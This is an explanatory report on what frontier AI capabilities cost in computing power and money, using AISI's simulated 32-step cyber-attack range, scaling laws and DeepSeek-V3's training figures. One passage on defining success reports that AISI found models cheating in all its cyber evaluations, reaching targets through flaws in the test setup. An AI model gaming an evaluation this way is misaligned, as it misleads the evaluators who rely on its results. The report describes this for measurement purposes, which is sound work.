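# What frontier AI capabilities cost in computing power, and how that cost shapes rivalry between states and developers

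## Compute, cost and capability: the background

The cost of an AI capability is the amount of computing power needed to produce and use it, multiplied by the price of that computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The cost of a given capability then falls from year to year, so other developers can build what only the richest could build at first. This pattern affects rivalry between developers and between states because it influences who gets a capability first, how long they alone have it, and whether a government that controls the supply of chips can prolong that period.

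A capability here is something specific that a system either can or cannot do. One example is completing all 32 steps of a simulated computer network attack built by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for evaluating advanced AI.

### Models, training and inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with rules for combining them with an input to produce an output. Software sets the weights during training by running examples through the model, measuring how far the outputs are from the correct ones, and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. For a language model, the basic training task is to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text.

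Developers train models in stages. Pre-training on a huge, varied dataset gives the model its general competence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model using chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass a program's checks, such as code that passes its tests.

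Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, one token at a time. One answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but the total over many answers can exceed it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counted roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token a model processes, and six for each token of training, because training also requires a backward pass through the network to work out the corrections. On that count, inference overtakes training once a model has processed about three times as many tokens as it was trained on, as models in popular products do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) concluded that most AI compute already went to inference, though the company estimates behind that conclusion date from 2021 or earlier.

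Using more compute for inference has also become a way to improve a model's results. So-called reasoning systems generate intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they can generate more of them. Analysts use the term test-time compute for extra inference used on a single task, whether for longer reasoning, repeated attempts or several copies of the model working together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use, and less from model size. A capability therefore costs money both to develop and each time it is used. A system that fails at a task on a budget of one dollar may succeed with a hundred dollars.

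### Chips, data centres and the units of measurement

Training and inference consist mostly of multiplication and addition, but in enormous quantities, and much of the work can run in parallel. Ordinary processors are poorly suited to this. AI chips, many of them descended from the graphics chips in gaming computers, specialize in it. *What you need to know about AI chips*, from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, gives a launch price of $34,000 for the H100, which the US company Nvidia brought out in 2022. A single AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven running continuously.

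Frontier developers need many thousands of these chips working as one machine. The chips exchange results constantly, so operators pack them close together. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard rack of 72 Nvidia chips that uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot remove that much heat fast enough, so the buildings need liquid cooling, as well as a power supply on the scale of a city's. Companies choose sites more for access to electricity than for closeness to customers.

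Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic step. The largest known run listed by Epoch AI trained Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, and used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need around 400,000 years to perform that many operations, even if it had enough memory.

The other unit, the H100-equivalent, measures a stock of chips while accounting for differences in their speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world's stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip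 Sales Data Explorer*. The unit is based on manufacturers' specifications, which can differ from real performance.

An H100-equivalent measures the rate at which chips can compute, while a FLOP total measures the amount of computation. To estimate how large a training run a fleet of chips could support, one also has to know how long the chips run and what fraction of their peak speed they achieve.

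### The scaling relation

Developers buy compute on this scale because they have good reason to expect a return. The measure of that return is the loss, a number for how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen before. Lower is better. Kaplan and his co-authors trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the general form of such a scaling law:

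L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here C is training compute and L(C) is the resulting loss. L∞ is the floor that the loss approaches, A is a constant that sets the scale, and α is the exponent that determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows. More compute lowers the loss, but each further unit lowers it by less.

Kaplan and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.05 when a developer divides compute well between model size and data, and they fitted the curve without a floor. With those values, doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.97, a reduction of 3%. Ten times the compute reduces the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. If $1 million of compute yields a loss of 3.0, then $10 million yields 2.67, $100 million yields 2.38 and $1 billion yields 2.12. The first additional $9 million lowers the loss by 0.33, while the last $900 million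 lowers it by 0.26.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes that the curve holds over many orders of magnitude, for images as well as text, but that theorists are still trying to explain why. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating it as a local empirical model, since its slope varies with experimental conditions. Sastry and colleagues record that later researchers revised the shape Kaplan's group had found, but not the general result that scale brings strong returns.

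Spending a billion dollars to reduce loss by a quarter of a point may still be worthwhile, because lower loss matters only for what it lets a model do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes performance, measured by a metric such as loss, from capability, meaning the problems a model can solve in the world. Capabilities may appear abruptly even though performance improves continuously. In the 32-step attack, for example, a system with a 90% chance of success at each step would complete the whole chain about 3% of the time, if the steps are independent. That rises to 19% at 95% per step, and to 72% at 99%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore turn a near-certain failure into a likely success, although these figures are only illustrative, since real steps differ in difficulty and a system can often retry.

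Some researchers argue that the abruptness comes partly from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady progress. Others reply that in practice, only complete success often counts. Both can be right. An attacker who completes 31 of 32 steps has not finished the attack, but an analyst who had tracked the success rate per step would have been less surprised by the next model.

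Pilz, Heim and Brown also express performance as a function of investment, p = f_a(f_h(i)). An investment of i dollars buys a number of operations at a rate f_h, which depends on the price and speed of chips. Those operations yield a performance p at a rate f_a, which depends on the quality of the developer's methods. As both rates improve over time, a given performance gets cheaper (the "access effect") and a given budget buys more performance (the "performance effect"). If everyone shares in the improvements, smaller developers keep gaining capabilities that were once exclusive, while the biggest spenders keep reaching new ones first. The lead shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as recognizing handwritten digits, where the top score stopped mattering years ago.

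### Why compute is a strategic resource

Data, algorithms and skilled people matter to AI as well, but compute stands out because a government can take physical control of it. Only one party can use a chip at a time, and whoever possesses the chip can deny a user access. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Large sites are hard to hide because their cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites photograph it.

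Few companies can make leading-edge AI chips. TSMC makes nearly all of them, in factories that are mostly in Taiwan. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds, and Epoch AI counts three main suppliers of the fast memory in each chip. A government with influence over any of these companies also has influence over everyone who depends on their products.

Once a researcher has published a method, anyone can use it, and law has a poor record of preventing that. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A model's trained weights are a computer file, which a thief can copy or a developer can publish. Publishing the weights makes the model open-weight, and the developer cannot then withdraw it. A rival without access to the weights can still use distillation, which means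 training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs an existing model to copy from, it helps developers who are behind but does not directly advance the frontier.

Copying a frontier model saves the follower much of the computing power needed for training, but the follower still needs chips to run the model. A single copy may need only a few dozen chips, while a service with many users needs thousands, so control over compute limits mass use of a copied model much more than it limits use by one determined user.

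The quantity of compute is a good first indication of what a party can do with AI, but a poor basis for a final judgement. A satellite image of a data centre does not show what its owner is running, and developers may learn to spread training over many smaller sites. Some specialised models with dangerous uses also need little compute.

### The parties, and what "race" means

Private companies do most of the spending. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok, called xAI in older sources) as the developers with the most compute in 2025 and 2026. All five are based in the United States or belong to US companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which gives those companies some influence too. Chinese developers such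 as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI compete using far less compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Governments influence access to computing power mainly through the supply of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several allies have joined it in restricting sales of the machines used to make them. China has responded with export controls on raw materials for chipmaking.

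Middle powers such as Britain, France and Japan have money and research talent but lack the chips and electricity to match the United States and China. Epoch AI expects AI data centres in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average power generation in the United States, 2.5% in China and 90% in Britain. A middle power can still host a few very large sites or rent capacity abroad, but renting exposes it to price rises and political pressure from the owners.

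In this field, parties that want the same thing are in a "race" when each goes faster, or takes less care, because it fears that another will get there first. This fear is strongest when competition is zero-sum because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, even a small relative lead can then bring outsized rewards. Two companies can race for customers without their governments racing, and the reverse is possible too.

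### The order of the questions

An analyst has to answer nine questions to get from a test result to a judgement about rivalry. They are best answered in order, because a mistake about what counts as the capability will distort every later conclusion about cost, dates and motives.

1. Which capability matters, and what result on what test would count as having it?
2. How much compute, and how much money, does it take to develop a model that passes the test?
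3. What does it cost to use such a model for the task once, for instance for one complete run through the 32-step attack?
4. How fast do the cost of development and the cost of use fall?
5. Who holds enough compute, or enough money to rent it, to pay at today's price?
6. How long after the first developer do others arrive, by their own training or by copying?
7. By how much do export controls raise the followers' costs or delay their arrival?
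8. Does the expected lead, given its size and duration, push developers and states to race?
9. Could the prospect of a rival's lead give a state reason to attack before the rival has it?

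## Choosing the capability threshold and the test for it

Nobody can estimate how much computing power "frontier AI" requires, because the phrase covers whatever the best models can do this year. An analyst needs a capability threshold, a stated level of performance on a test. It must specify the task, the success rate, the budget per attempt and the safeguards in place. "AI that can hack companies" specifies none of these. A usable threshold would be that the model, with its safeguards switched off and at most 100 million tokens per attempt, completes all 32 steps of the simulated network attack in at least half of its attempts. Changing any of these terms may change which model qualifies first, when it does so and how much computing power it required.

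### The running example

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls its 32-step attack "The Last Ones". AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the target as a simulated company network with four subnets and about 20 machines. The model begins with access to the network. Its objective, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. It has to scout the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials and move from one machine to the next. It works by issuing commands and reading the results in Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing. The evaluators group the steps into nine milestones so they can also score incomplete attempts.

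AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gave an earlier estimate of 14 hours. The best run in that study completed 22 steps, but those represented only about 6 of the 14 hours. The later steps take longer, so the share of steps completed overstates how much of the work a model has done.

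With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed on the range rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The first complete attacks appear in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI later tested a version of the same model saved at a later stage of its development, called a newer checkpoint, and published the result in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The latest figures come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. All the results below are from attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

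| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | none | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | UK AISI / CAISI |

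Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 averaged almost the same number of steps, but only Kimi K3 ever finished, and its one success in ten attempts may have been luck. Even so, the average number of steps and the completion rate measure different things, and a threshold must be defined by one of them.

### What passing the test means

The Last Ones has no defenders, does not penalize a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route to the target that its builders deliberately included. A model that passes can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access. A state that wants to break into a rival's defence ministry needs a much more capable model.

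AISI therefore built harder ranges. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported on a simulated network with stronger security and no planted route. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* had listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the best model on The Last Ones, so a single model can be well above one cyber threshold and well below another.

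Zero Energy also has gaps. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), no security team responded to the attack, the testers had turned off one of Windows' main protections for credentials, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to shield. But AISI considers the results a floor, since better tools or a larger budget could improve them. Diario TI adds that AISI had not expected any public model to complete the range in 2026. Anyone who ties a threshold to one test should have a harder one ready, because models may pass the first before the analysis is finished.

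Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the target through a flaw in the test setup has shown some skill, but perhaps not the skill that defines the threshold.

### A 50% or an 80% success rate

On The Last Ones, the later Mythos Preview checkpoint scored 6 out of 10, and the best result in the July assessment was 7 out of 10. Both scores meet a 50% threshold but not an 80% one. The capability had therefore arrived by May 2026 if the threshold is 50%, but had not arrived by July if it is 80%. GPT-6 Astra would very likely reach 80% on The Last Ones, though this is inferred from its results on a different, harder range.

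Ten attempts are too few to separate the two bars with confidence. A model with a true success rate of 80% would finish six or fewer out of ten about 12% of the time, while one with a true rate of 50% would finish six or more about 38% of the time. Even 12 successes in a row would happen 7% of the time at a true rate of 80%. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of similar tests, found that results varied greatly from run to run.

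An attacker who can try again may not need a high success rate per attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 30% of attempts, which gives it a 51% chance of at least one success in two attempts and 83% in five. The later checkpoint succeeded in 60%, which gives it an 84% chance in two. The difference between the thresholds is therefore partly a difference in token budget, since reaching 80% takes up to 500 million tokens with the earlier version and up to 200 million with the later one. Repeated attempts are an option only where failure has no consequences. On a network with alert defenders, an attacker who fails once may not get a second attempt, so the analyst should require an 80% success rate on a single try.

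For a cost estimate the 50% bar is more practical, since published results fall on both sides of it.

### The budget and the safeguards

A model's score means little unless the reader knows how many tokens the model was allowed to use. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that the models lacked the capability. AISI and METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, have both collected data on how many tokens a task takes. AISI finds that the number rises with the time a skilled person would need, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that would take a person 20 times as long therefore takes a model roughly 8 to 20 times as many tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

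METR (2026) sensibly proposes that a measure of capability must include spending when extra spending raises the score a lot. Otherwise, the score at a reasonable budget is enough. Results on The Last Ones should include spending, because the best models were still improving at 100 million tokens, a budget that cost about $85 with Opus 4.6.

Whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off depends on whose capability is being measured. AISI and its US partner switched them off for the American models to find out the most those models could do. That is the right test for what a developer, a government with privileged access, or a thief who has copied the weights could do. An ordinary customer gets much less capability. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, while GPT-5.6-Cyber,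 a less restricted version for defenders, responded to 95%. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

### Other yardsticks

Cyber ranges suit cost estimates because a computer can run the whole test and record what it used. Biological and chemical capabilities are harder because the concern is mostly uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it, and measuring uplift takes human participants and often a laboratory. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated in December 2025 that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at lab work previously beyond them. Such a finding matters a great deal for policy, but it doesn't include a token budget, and the cost of the capability would also include the person's time and equipment.

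Human trials also go out of date quickly. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes participants who struggled with the harder hacking challenges for up to eight hours, even with help from the chatbots available in August 2025. By the time RAND published the paper, users with no cyber expertise could solve all of those challenges with AI agents.

Time horizons are the best-known general measure of capability. METR records how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then fits a curve of a model's success rate against those times. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. AISI uses the same method for narrow cyber tasks, with a success rate of 80%.

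If a model's odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length, its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, because the odds are 1 to 1 at a 50% success rate and 4 to 1 at 80%. A model that completes 20-hour tasks half the time would then complete only 5-hour tasks 80% of the time. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the arrival of a 20-hour capability by two doublings, or about eight months. The halving is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic, and a real curve may be steeper or flatter.

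A time horizon is useful for showing a trend across many tasks, but much less useful for dating one particular capability, because people and models find different things hard. The horizon also depends on the token budget. AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the leading models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The tests also have too few long tasks. AISI's longest narrow cyber task takes a person 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks estimated at over eight hours on every attempt. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Neither set of tasks can establish whether a model can do a 20-hour job such as The Last Ones.

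The automation of AI research may be the capability with the largest strategic consequences, since a developer who has it could use it to develop other capabilities sooner. It is also the hardest to define and test, because research has no agreed endpoint and the most informative evidence comes from inside companies, where outsiders cannot rerun the test. An analyst can instead estimate the computing power needed for a narrower capability, such as reproducing a published result within a set budget, but should not call a system with that capability an automated researcher.

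Composite indices, at the other extreme, combine a model's results into a single number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on many benchmarks and estimates each one's difficulty along with each model's capability, so it can compare models that took different tests. The US center's cyber score uses a related method, on a scale where 400 more points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. That would turn a 50% chance into 91%, or a 10% chance into 53%. Moving from 50% to 80% takes about 240 points.

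An index like this is useful for estimating how far one developer trails another, but it makes a poor threshold. A score does not identify any task the model can do, and two models with the same score may differ sharply in cyber or biology capabilities. The ECI can help an analyst guess which models are worth testing on the range, but it cannot replace those tests.

### The thresholds developers set for themselves

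Leading developers publish thresholds that commit them to stronger protections. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two for cyber, "High" and "Critical". GPT-5.6-Cyber reached only High, according to Axios, while OpenAI classes both Astra models as Critical. The framework's 2025 text classed a model as Critical if it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. The runs on Zero Energy come close to that description, as does the finding in Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

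Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, and another for novel ones, CB-2. It treats CB-1 as reached, but in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

These declarations matter because a company has to act on them. But each reflects the company's overall judgement of many tests, not a single pass rate or token budget, and a cautious company may declare a threshold reached before it is sure. Although a declaration is a reason to examine a model closely, the analyst still has to choose a test to measure how much computing power the model's capabilities require.

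### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly used compute thresholds instead of capability thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP above which a rule applies, whatever the model can do. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and current state laws in California and New York use the same figure.

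Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains why rules use a threshold based on training compute. Rules tied to capability would be more direct, but governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release, when it may already have caused harm or been stolen. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts. A compute threshold also spares smaller developers, since few companies can afford a run large enough to reach it.

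That last advantage fades as more models cross the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first known model above 10^26 FLOP. Its central projection is about 30 such models by the start of 2027 (10 in the low scenario, 80 in the high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI counts only notable, publicly known models, so the true numbers would be higher. It also assumes that the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year. At that rate, a threshold set at the level of the largest run would be a tenth of that level's successor 18 months later. Lawmakers can either raise the threshold, as Belfield expects them to, or supervise hundreds of models.

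A worse problem is that training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. Reinforcement learning can make an existing model much better at reasoning with modest additional compute. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's R1 and V3 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training, though the two differ in what they can do. In distillation, a model learns from a stronger one, but its compute total excludes the compute used to train the stronger model. It can therefore stay well below a legal threshold that the stronger model exceeded.

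Training FLOP does not include test-time compute. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, at two operations per parameter, an attempt at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens takes about 2×10^19 FLOP, one five-millionth of the 10^26 threshold. Yet a budget of that size determined whether a model could finish the attack. A regulator can still use training FLOP to decide which models to test, as Belfield proposes, but the test has to allow at least as much compute as a serious attacker would use.

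## Estimating the compute and cost of developing a model

Once the threshold is fixed, the next step is to estimate how many operations it takes to develop a model that meets it, and then what those operations cost. The best model to practise on is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. It is old by now, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives its size, training data, chip-hours and an assumed price, which developers of closed models mostly do not publish.

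### Counting operations

At six operations per parameter for each token of training, as Kaplan and colleagues counted, training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens.

The calculation uses only active parameters, which matters for a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3. Its network contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Of its 671 billion parameters, 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimated training compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0×10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

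The formula is an approximation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same formula and leaves out the operations that relate each token to earlier ones, which it estimates at about 2% of the total for its model. Leaving out reinforcement learning can cause a much larger error. In that stage, the model generates many attempts at each task before learning from them, and a count of pre-training tokens includes none of this compute. The omission is trivial for DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training took 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours, but developers have since put far more compute into post-training.

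### Counting chips

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip's operations per second, and utilization is the fraction of it that goes into useful training. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines the usual measure, model FLOP utilization (MFU), as tokens processed per second times operations per token, divided by peak speed.

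DeepSeek's disclosures are enough to calculate utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed used in training. The company used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or just under two months, so each chip handled about 1,540 tokens per second. At 222 billion operations per token, each chip performed 3.4×10^14 operations per second, about 35% of its 9.89×10^14 peak for 16-bit arithmetic. Dividing by all 2.788 million chip-hours, including the later stages, lowers the figure to 33%.

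But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles faster. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses an 8-bit peak of about 1.5×10^15 operations per second for the H800, which puts utilization in pre-training at only 23%. This percentage and the 16-bit one describe the same run, but combining the 8-bit peak with the 16-bit percentage would overstate the compute by half.

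Utilization is usually the least certain number in the calculation. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models when it looked for a trend, and found that utilization rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year. Newer chips don't guarantee higher utilization. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady running on Nvidia's B300, and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. An analyst who assumed 35% for that run would have estimated nearly twice the compute it actually used.

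The chip method needs neither the parameter count nor the token count, so it also works for closed models when details of the hardware leak. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data from the research firm SemiAnalysis that GPT-4 was trained on around 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100. If utilization was between 20% and 40%, the run used between 1.3×10^25 and 2.9×10^25 FLOP. Even the low end of that range is several times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

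### Putting a price on the run

The conversion from operations to dollars, in the form Denain and Wu use, is:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

DeepSeek disclosed that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, which cost $5.576 million at its assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Without the disclosed hours, the estimate would have been much less certain. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and for the same number of operations those ranges give a cost between $4 million and $18 million.

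The $5.6 million figure is a reasonable estimate of the cost of the final training run, but it understates the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek excludes the cost of earlier research and of ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one component to see what it contributes. The figure also omits salaries and the cost of training the model from DeepSeek's R1 series whose reasoning V3 learned to imitate. It assumes a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, so it doesn't measure how much money a company must raise to obtain 2,048 chips.

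Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, set out three accounting methods, which answer different questions.

**Amortized hardware and energy.** This method charges the run only for the value that the chips lose while it lasts. Chips lose value mainly because better ones appear, and Cottier and colleagues set the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year. The cost is then:

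cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

The value per chip must include the rest of the server and the network. Cottier and colleagues multiply the price of a bare chip by about 1.64 for the server and by 1.23 for the connections between servers. Using the H100's launch price of $34,000 as a proxy for the H800's gives an installed value of about $69,000 per chip, falling to about $50,000 after a year. The DeepSeek run used 318 chip-years, so the hardware lost about $5.1 million in value. Electricity adds perhaps $0.3 million, at one kilowatt per chip and ten cents per kilowatt-hour, for a total of $5.4 million.

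The **cloud rental** method multiplies chip-hours by the market rent. It is simple, and it is the right method for a newcomer that owns no chips. It overstates the cost for frontier developers because they own their hardware or have negotiated private terms. Cottier and colleagues found that its estimates were, on average, about twice as high as those from the amortized method. The two methods give nearly the same result for DeepSeek-V3, at least partly because $2 per chip-hour is a low rent.

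The third method covers a model's whole development, adding the compute for experiments, failed attempts and evaluation, and the pay of research staff. Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models because it requires estimating how much each listed contributor worked on the project. Counting company shares as part of pay, they found that staff made up 29% to 49% of the total cost, computing hardware 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%. The highest staff share, for Google's Gemini Ultra, is based on a list of 941 contributors, many of whom probably did little.

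None of the three covers the cost of buying the machines. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the amortized cost of the training run was $40 million. The purchase price is often more relevant to judging who can enter the race, since a developer that cannot rent must have the whole sum before training starts. For a developer that can rent, or that already owns a cluster and will reuse it, the cost of entry is 10 to 100 times lower.

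### Research costs more than the final run

Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run. They based that range on public information about GPT-3, two open models from 2022 and Meta's infrastructure. Newer financial data suggests a much larger multiple.

Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the cost of the training runs that produced their released models. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The figures for the third company, OpenAI, come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

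| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Experiments are expensive partly because small ones can give misleading results. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest past improvements in method showed little or no benefit in small models, so a developer needs a lot of compute to find out whether an idea works.

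The shares are rough. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of each final run for the Chinese companies, and a single video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's total. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu also had to guess how efficiently chips run during reinforcement learning, giving a range of 5% to 20% in the text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. The shares are in dollars, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations because experiments involve more idle time.

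Even so, all three companies spent at least four times as much on R&D compute as on final training runs, and OpenAI spent about ten times as much. Better data explains only part of the gap from the older range. Cottier and colleagues were estimating the compute used to develop one model, while a company's yearly research budget also pays for ideas that will only be useful in later models, or never. The company budget is the better guide to what it costs to be a frontier developer, but it is too high an estimate for a follower who already knows which ideas worked.

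The different methods give very different prices for DeepSeek-V3:

| What the price covers | Estimate for DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| Final run, amortized hardware and energy | $5.4 million |
| Final run, rented at $2 an hour | $5.6 million |
| Whole development with staff, using the multiple from Cottier and colleagues | $9–44 million |
| Whole development with staff, using the shares from Denain and Wu | $35–114 million |
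| Buying the cluster | $140 million |

Only the rental figure comes from DeepSeek. The others apply ratios from other companies, and Cottier and colleagues warn against extending their staff shares to new models. In early 2025, some people said a frontier-class model now cost under $6 million, while others said the real cost was twenty times as much. Even with its rough estimates, the table shows that both could have been right, because they were measuring different costs.

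### How fast spending has grown

Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to 41 models, each of which ranked in the top ten for training compute when it was released. The amortized cost of the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. The choice of method therefore hardly affects the growth rate, although it changes the estimated cost of a given model by a factor of two. If amortized cost kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, it would rise from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about $1 billion at the start of 2027.

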